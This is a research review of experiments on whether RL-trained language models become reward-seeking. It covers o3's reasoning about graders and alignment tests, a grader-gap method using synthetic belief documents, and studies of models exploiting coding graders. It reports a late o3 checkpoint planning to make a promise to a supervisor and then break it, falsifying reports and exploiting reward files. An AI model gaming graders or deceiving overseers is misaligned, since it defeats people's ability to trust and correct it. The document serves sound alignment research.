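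| Starting rate | Any number of environments with no push | 10 environments that favour it | 30 environments that favour it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 60% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 1.5% | 99.7% |

The starting point largely determines the result with ten such environments but hardly matters with thirty. If the graders are sound and both kinds of attempt earn the same reward, however, the models stay as different as they were at the start, no matter how many tasks the developer adds. Environments where wrong guesses about the grader lose reward would have the opposite effect from the first kind and could cancel it out.

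The calculation tends to overstate the effect of task variety because it assumes that training shifts both models by the same amount. In the equations from *Physics of RL*, training reinforces a rarer tendency less, so the starting point would matter for longer. If a model never thinks about its grader, extra tasks promote reward-seeking only if one of them leads the model to think about it.

New kinds of task also weaken the protection that high reward gives. The skill-first copy is safe on readable coding tests because it already passes them. If the developer then adds a game that the copy plays badly and whose score it can manipulate, the copy is back in the exploit-first position in that environment. Adding more unfamiliar tasks would keep recreating this situation unless ordinary skill carried over well from the old ones. Adding thousands more coding problems with hidden tests would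 recreate it much less, because they draw on a familiar skill.

Hebbar and Hubinger raise the possibility that, late in training, a model might develop general reasoning machinery that handles many cases with few weights and replaces much of what it learned earlier. Very diverse tasks would presumably make such machinery more useful. If this happened, checks halfway through training would be weak evidence about the final model, because an aim that had looked stable could disappear along with the habits that supported it.

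Developers can also use variety to strengthen the aims they intend. Kutasov and colleagues added more varied instructions and tool descriptions to chat environments about harmful requests, although the model never needed the tools. When training included these versions, behaviour in the fictional dilemmas improved faster. They argue that developers can no longer assume standard alignment data will generalise as well as before, because the environments that teach other skills are multiplying and changing quickly. On this view, an early aim is most likely to last if its training covers the same range of settings as the tasks that might displace it.

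## Experiments on reward-seeking in trained language models

A task-seeking model and a reward-seeking model behave alike as long as the grader rewards the intended work, so high scores are not evidence of one over the other. Some researchers have looked for the difference in models' written reasoning. Others have changed what a model believes about its grader and checked whether its behaviour changed to match.

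### What models write about their graders

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, examined part of the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's o3 that came before any safety training. They looked for what they call metagaming, which is when a model reasons about feedback or oversight that isn't part of the scenario in its prompt. In a scenario about falsifying records, for example, the model considered whether the scoring would check for certain keywords.

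Such reasoning increased both on alignment tests and on OpenAI's hard engineering tasks. One kind, in which the model reasons that it is in an alignment test, rose from 2% to 20.6% of samples on the alignment tests. The training had included no alignment environments, so the reasoning had generalized beyond the tasks that produced it. The argument from task diversity depends on this kind of generalization, although the result doesn't show that diversity caused it.

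In the scenario about falsifying records, metagaming rose steadily while the model's reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning alone does not explain the increase. The model also got no better at distinguishing tests from real conversations when researchers asked it to, which suggests that its inclination to think about tests changed more than its ability to recognise them.

In another test, the model learned that scoring above a threshold on a set of questions would block its deployment. Its reasoning about being evaluated increased over training in this version, but not in one where scoring below the threshold blocked deployment.

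OpenAI's later safety training did not consistently remove the habit:

| Test | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, released o3 | Change in misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coding task that is impossible to complete | 62.1% | 58.3% | Not given |
| Questions where a high score blocks deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% | Rose from 1.7% to 10.8% |
| A temptation to falsify records | 54.9% | 2.7% | Fell from 95.2% to 0.7% |

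The result in the last row could be a real success, or the model may have learned to stop writing these thoughts down. Schoen and Nitishinskaya were still working on a way to tell which. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), an earlier paper by Schoen and colleagues, found that the released o3 sometimes wrote that a scenario looked like an alignment test, and that this affected how often it misbehaved.

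Written reasoning is still weak evidence of reward-seeking. A model can write about its grader and then not act on those thoughts, or act on a belief about its grader without writing it down. Late in o3's training, its reasoning was often so long and changeable that the researchers couldn't tell which thought had led to the final action.

### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring behaviour. They make two copies of a model, give them opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards, and test both on the same tasks. If the copies behave differently, their beliefs about the grader must have affected what they did.

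To give each copy its belief, the researchers trained it on thousands of invented articles, memos, textbooks and forum threads written as if the belief were true. As in pretraining, the copy learned to predict the text. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never how AI models respond, so a copy can't pick up the behaviour by imitation. If the researchers had simply described the grader in the prompt, a capable model might not have believed them or might have suspected a test, because the beliefs are false and often odd, such as that OpenAI's leadership cares deeply about quotation marks.

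An early version of the experiment used documents about only one party, and it failed. The researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about an invented EU regulation that required a certain coding style. The model concluded that the leadership would want to comply with the regulation, and adopted the style. A model whose only goal was to help users could reason similarly, since users might like a style that graders reward.

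The final method therefore puts two parties in conflict. Let f be a feature of the model's code, such as double quotation marks, and let ¬f be the alternative, single ones. In one copy's documents, the grader G prefers f and another party D prefers ¬f. The other copy's documents reverse this. If R₁ is the share of the first copy's answers that have the feature and R₂ is the share for the second copy, the grader gap is

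$$\text{gap}=R_1-R_2.$$

For example, if the first copy uses double quotation marks in 70% of its answers and the second in 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed D would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both D and the grader would have a gap of about zero.

Most of the results use log-odds instead of percentages:

$$\text{log-odds gap}=\ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1}-\ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}.$$

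The comparison uses log-odds because a feature that already appears in nearly every answer has little room to become more common. A rise from 90% to 99% gives a log-odds gap of 2.4, while a rise from 50% to 59% gives only 0.36. The researchers add one imaginary answer with the feature and one without it to each count so that the log-odds are never infinite.

They measured three style choices that make no difference to whether code is correct:

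- building a list with a compact expression called a comprehension or with a loop
- using double or single quotation marks
- catching errors or letting the program stop

The documents covered four parties: an OpenAI grader, the users of AI coding tools, OpenAI's leadership and the invented EU law. Each party had a closely matched amount of text for each preference, about 4,600 documents or roughly 10 million tokens. The researchers also tested pairs without the grader, such as users against leadership. If a model had merely become more obedient to whatever its documents described, the gaps should grow for these pairs too.

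### Testing the method on models with a known aim

Højmark and colleagues checked that the gap measures what it should by training three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights: one to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short Python tasks, each version sided with the party it was trained to please in every pairing. For example, the grader-pleasing version had a gap of 81 points in the grader's favour when the documents set the grader against users.

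The method worked less well for the user-pleasing version on three other kinds of coding task, where that version leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers point out that the original model already favoured the grader, and that the user-pleasing version had learned its new aim less well than the other two versions. Even so, the user-pleasing version favoured users more than the original model did on all four kinds of task.

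This suggests that changes in the gap are more trustworthy than its absolute size. If the documents about graders are more persuasive than those about users, every model will seem to favour the grader. That bias can't easily explain why one version of a model has a larger gap than another after training on the same documents.

The three versions are also an easier test than a real model. They learned their aims by imitating examples, which may have taught them only a superficial habit of mentioning and pleasing one party. A tendency that developed over a long reinforcement learning run could be harder to detect.

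### The grader gap over o3's training

The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved versions, from the same stretch of o3's training, before safety training. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for every combination of three style choices, six pairs of parties and two directions of preference. They tested the copies on 14 coding evaluations. Ten of these put the coding task inside a scenario with a temptation, such as a chance to disable a monitor, but the researchers scored only the style of the code.

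Averaged over all 14, the gap trended upward from early to late training for pairs that included the grader, and stayed flat or changed much less for the other pairs. The table gives the probability, under the researchers' statistical model, that the gap was larger at the late checkpoint than at the early one.

| Evaluation | Grader against users | Grader against leadership | Grader against EU law |
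|---|---|---|---|
| Short Python tasks | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| Coding after making a promise | Over 99.9% | 99.4% | Over 99.9% |
| Coding with an ethical dilemma | 17.1% | 88.6% | Over 99.9% |
| Longer exercises with tools | 65.8% | 80.6% | 59.8% |
| Average of all 14 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The increase is therefore clear on average but uneven. Of the 42 comparisons that involve the grader, 27 have a probability above 95%, compared with 6 of the 42 that don't involve it. The evidence is weakest on the longer exercises, which are the closest of the original four to real programming work. Models may seek reward less there, or the copies may not have recalled their documents, a problem that Højmark and colleagues found was worse in complex settings.

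These probabilities account for chance differences between answers, but not between copies. Each rate comes from a single copy, and another copy trained on the same beliefs might give a somewhat different rate. When the researchers trained one copy of a smaller model five times, its final rates stayed within 4 points of each other. This suggests that differences between copies are small, but the five runs used sets of documents that overlapped by more than 80% and an earlier training recipe.

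### When the grader rewards breaking a promise

Following a grader's preference about quotation marks does not harm the user, so Højmark and colleagues ran a second experiment in which following the grader meant being dishonest. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were swapped.

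In the test, the model can finish a coding task only with a restricted tool. To get access, it has to promise a supervisor that it will never use that tool. It can then keep its promise and fail, or break it and finish the task.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Gap | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.7 |
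| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

Each rate comes from about 300 attempts, so chance variation between attempts can't explain the difference between the checkpoints. In one transcript the researchers selected, the late checkpoint's reasoning covered the leadership's demand for honesty and how a grader would mark the attempt, and it ended with a plan to make the promise and then break it.

The late checkpoint broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read any of the documents. Learning that the grader rewarded completion therefore hardly changed its behaviour, and neither did learning that the leadership demanded honesty. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty did change its behaviour. The early checkpoint became much more honest after reading either set of documents, perhaps because both sets discuss honesty at length.

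In a second test, the model had to falsify regulatory reports to avoid bad consequences. Its beliefs about the grader again made a small difference early in training and a large one later.

This result is the strongest evidence so far that reinforcement learning can make a model's honesty depend on its grader. It also fits Redwood Research's expectation that developers could redirect a reward-seeking model by changing its beliefs about what earns reward. But the documents described situations much like the test, in which a rule blocks a task and the model can secretly break the rule. The result might be weaker in situations less like those in the documents.

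### Other explanations for the growing gap

The late checkpoint might have been better at recalling its documents while it worked. It mentioned them more often, and these mentions were almost always about the grader. To check whether this explained the result, Højmark and colleagues repeated the analysis using only answers in which the model had correctly recalled a party's preference. The average gap still grew for all three grader pairings, with a probability of at least 99.7%. However, this check kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on each of the ten added tasks. Recalling the grader's preferences more readily may also be part of becoming reward-seeking, in which case removing its effect would hide some of the change.

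The researchers also ruled out simpler explanations. The gap grew even among answers with reasoning of similar length, and it grew in both log-odds and percentage points. The late checkpoint rated the documents as slightly less realistic than the early one did, but the drop was similar for all four parties. The researchers have not tested another possible explanation, that getting better at coding makes a model pay more attention to anything connected with code, including graders. They suggest testing this by setting the grader against Python's official style guide.

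A more serious difficulty is that a cheaper version of the experiment did not show the same trend. When the researchers stated the conflicting preferences in the prompt, both checkpoints leaned towards the grader, but the late one did not consistently lean further:

- With the preferences in the user's message, the gap between grader and users rose from 56 to 69 points over training, while the gap between grader and leadership went from 50 to 48.
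- With the preferences in the system or developer instructions, the early checkpoint had the larger gaps.
- On five other tests with prompts, the early checkpoint was more reward-seeking on two, the late one on another two, and they tied on the last.

Højmark and colleagues think the late checkpoint's metagaming distorts these results, because a model that suspects it is being tested may give the answer it thinks the tester wants. This happened with GPT-5.5, where adding one odd line to the prompt changed the gaps from 19 and 40 points in the grader's favour to 9 and 5 points against it. But the o3 checkpoints rarely both said they had recognised a test and went against the grader. The late checkpoint was also worse at following instructions generally, which would shrink its gaps regardless of its goal.

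The researchers prefer the document method partly because it gives the trend they expected, but that is poor evidence that the method works. It usually identified the right party in models with a known aim, which is a better reason to trust it. However, they had to adjust the documents and training extensively before the method worked reliably, so if it found no reward-seeking in a new model, it would be hard to know whether the model doesn't seek reward or the method missed it.

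The method might also stop working as models improve. In a discussion of the paper by Højmark and colleagues, one of them expected that more capable models might notice that the documents are false.

### Training models on many tasks they can exploit

In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov started from Cotra's worry about what intensive reinforcement learning might teach a model. They trained GPT-OSS 120b and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 on a large set of coding environments with exploitable graders. Some of these environments already existed, and the researchers built others to require many different exploits.

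Earlier experiments often used only one to three exploits that worked on every problem. A model could memorise such an exploit without thinking about the task or the grader. Yudelson and Ivanov hoped that a wider variety of exploits would force models to reason about each situation and so learn something more general. They also gave the models no documents about exploits, so the models had to discover exploits during training.

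Both models learned to exploit their graders reliably. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before doing so, while Kimi never said it was going to cheat. The training was less varied than the researchers had planned. They had designed one environment so that no single exploit would work on every problem, but both models found one that did, though neither came to rely on it.

The trained models also exploited graders more often in environments they had not seen, including a chess test and a task about obtaining extra computing power. In the computing power task, GPT-OSS found exploits that the researchers had not anticipated. But on some tests that closely resembled the training, the models missed exploits that the researchers had expected them to find every time. They tended to stop after trying their first idea, and they sometimes misunderstood what would earn reward.

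Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models learned separate strategies and a slight preference for using them over honest work. They argue that a general drive for reward would have produced fairly even gains wherever reward was available.

The researchers also found almost no bad behaviour where there was no obvious reward. In earlier work by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, training on exploitable tasks had made models broadly misaligned, but these models scored around zero on the same tests. The researchers then tried to provoke broader misalignment by telling GPT-OSS partway through training that exploiting the grader was completely unacceptable. Its reward dropped for a while and recovered as it went back to exploiting the grader, but it showed no other misbehaviour.

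This absence of wider misbehaviour doesn't count against reward-seeking. A model that cared only about reward would have no reason to sabotage anything or give malicious advice when no reward was at stake.

One of their explanations for the lack of broader misalignment contradicts the argument from task diversity. A model that learns a few simple exploits might come to see itself as a cheat, which could affect everything it does, whereas a model that meets many different exploits might learn each one separately. But they also suggest that their tasks may not have been varied enough to produce a general drive. Their experiment can't settle which explanation is right because they did not train a comparison model on fewer environments.

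They describe the first explanation as somewhat post hoc and list other possible causes. Nearly all of their environments involved software engineering, and the models exploited graders much more often in those than in others. The training may have been too short or poorly tuned, particularly for Kimi. A slight length penalty may also have discouraged the models from searching for exploits.

### A toolkit or a general drive?

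Højmark and colleagues reached a different conclusion about two models that Redwood Research had trained, again starting from gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, and that had learned to exploit coding graders. On one style choice in the short Python tasks, the average grader gap rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that exploited graders, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi. Most of the other comparisons also showed larger gaps, although Kimi's results were unclear on the task with the promise.

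The documents about coding style never mentioned the exploits the models had learned. Højmark and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had acquired a broad tendency to satisfy graders, not just a set of exploits.

The two studies may have used the same trained models. Both began with the same starting models, both list the researcher Aghyad Deeb in their acknowledgments, and both report that GPT-OSS learned to exploit graders more strongly and more openly than Kimi. But neither study confirms the match, and Højmark and colleagues cite a forthcoming Redwood Research paper for details of their models. If the models are different, some of the disagreement could come from how each pair was trained.

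Even if they are the same, both conclusions could be partly right, because the two studies measured different things. A model can use a grader's preferred style just by remembering the preference and acting on it. To exploit an unfamiliar environment, it has to suspect a weakness, search for it and work out how to use it. A model that strongly values reward but is bad at searching would do well on the style test and unevenly on the exploits.

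Some of what Yudelson and Ivanov observed fits this description. In a number-guessing environment, both models rarely explored enough to find the most rewarding action, but they took it once they had found it. In a maze environment, the model could have found the file that calculated its reward. It rarely looked, but when it did, it exploited the file successfully. Yudelson and Ivanov agree that limited ability probably explains some of the unevenness, but they remain fairly sure that the models had no strong general drive to seek reward.

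A drive limited to coding tasks could also explain the style results. Short Python problems are close to what the models were trained on, and a model could learn to meet the expectations of coding graders without caring about a chat rater's approval or a game's score. Such a drive would be broader than a list of exploits, and it would be consistent with exploiting spreading less outside software.

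Researchers could test these possibilities by telling Yudelson and Ivanov's models where to find the weakness in each new environment. If the models then exploited it nearly every time, their earlier failure to find the weaknesses would explain the uneven results. If they still often did the task honestly, the desire for reward would seem to be limited to familiar settings. Researchers could also measure the grader gap on tasks without code, such as writing advice or summarising a report, to test how far the tendency extends.

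### More training or more varied training

Neither study tests whether task diversity itself increases reward-seeking. To do that, researchers would have to vary the number of environments while keeping the amount of training fixed.

The late o3 checkpoint had more reinforcement learning than the early one, so it had made more attempts, encountered more graders and practised every skill for longer. Any of these differences could have increased the grader gap, even if all of the tasks had been of one kind. The comparison for the models that learned to exploit graders has the same problem, because the original models had none of the extra training.

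One reader of the paper by Højmark and colleagues suggested that diverse training might contribute to reward-seeking through concepts a language model already has from pretraining, such as tests, evaluators and success criteria. These concepts are likely to become useful somewhere in a wide enough range of environments, and training would then strengthen them. This is plausible, but long training on a single kind of coding task with unit tests could also strengthen them.

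Suppose that researchers trained three copies of a model as follows:

| Copy | Environments | Attempts in each | Total attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| B | 10 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| C | 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 |

Comparing only A with C wouldn't show whether a larger grader gap came from more environments or from ten times as much training. B and C have the same total amount of training, so a larger gap in C than in B would be evidence that diversity matters. If B and C had equal gaps and both were larger than A's, the amount of training would be the better explanation.

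C gets less practice in each environment than B, so it will probably be less skilled at each task, which complicates even this design. In the mathematical model from *Physics of RL*, lower skill is part of how diversity increases reward-seeking, because thinking about the grader stays useful for longer when ordinary skill is low. Comparing A with C would help, because both get the same amount of practice in each environment.

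The researchers would also need to keep the share of exploitable tasks the same in every copy's training. Otherwise, adding environments might add more faulty graders, which reward exploitation however varied the tasks are. They would need to train each copy several times, because behaviour that is rare early in training can become common in one run and disappear in another.

Other experiments have used parts of such a design but did not measure reward-seeking. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data and Curricula* (2026) compared a Llama model with 8 billion weights trained on 25,000 real programming-contest problems to the same model trained on 20,000 artificial ones from four environments. The model trained on four environments did better on mathematics, which was outside its training, despite having fewer problems. This suggests that variety can help ordinary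 skill carry over to other tasks, which in the mathematical model makes reward-seeking less likely to take over. But one set of problems was real and the other artificial, so the number of environments may not be the only cause.

Reward hacking can spread without such a wide range of tasks. *Countdown-Code* (2026), which introduces a testbed for studying how reward hacking arises, found that it carried over to HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, and at lower rates to harder problems from LeetCode, a coding-practice site. An experiment on task diversity therefore needs a comparison model with narrow training, since some of the spread would probably occur without diverse tasks.

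Running many versions of a large training run is expensive. *SimHack* (2026) studies one part of the problem more cheaply by simulating training to predict when reward hacking will become detectable. It varies the model's size, the number of attempts, the learning rate and the order of the tasks one at a time, and predicts how each change would shift the start of reward hacking. Varying the number of environments in the same way could help researchers choose which full training runs are worth the cost. They would still have to measure the grader gap in those runs, because reward hacking alone doesn't show that a model is reward-seeking.
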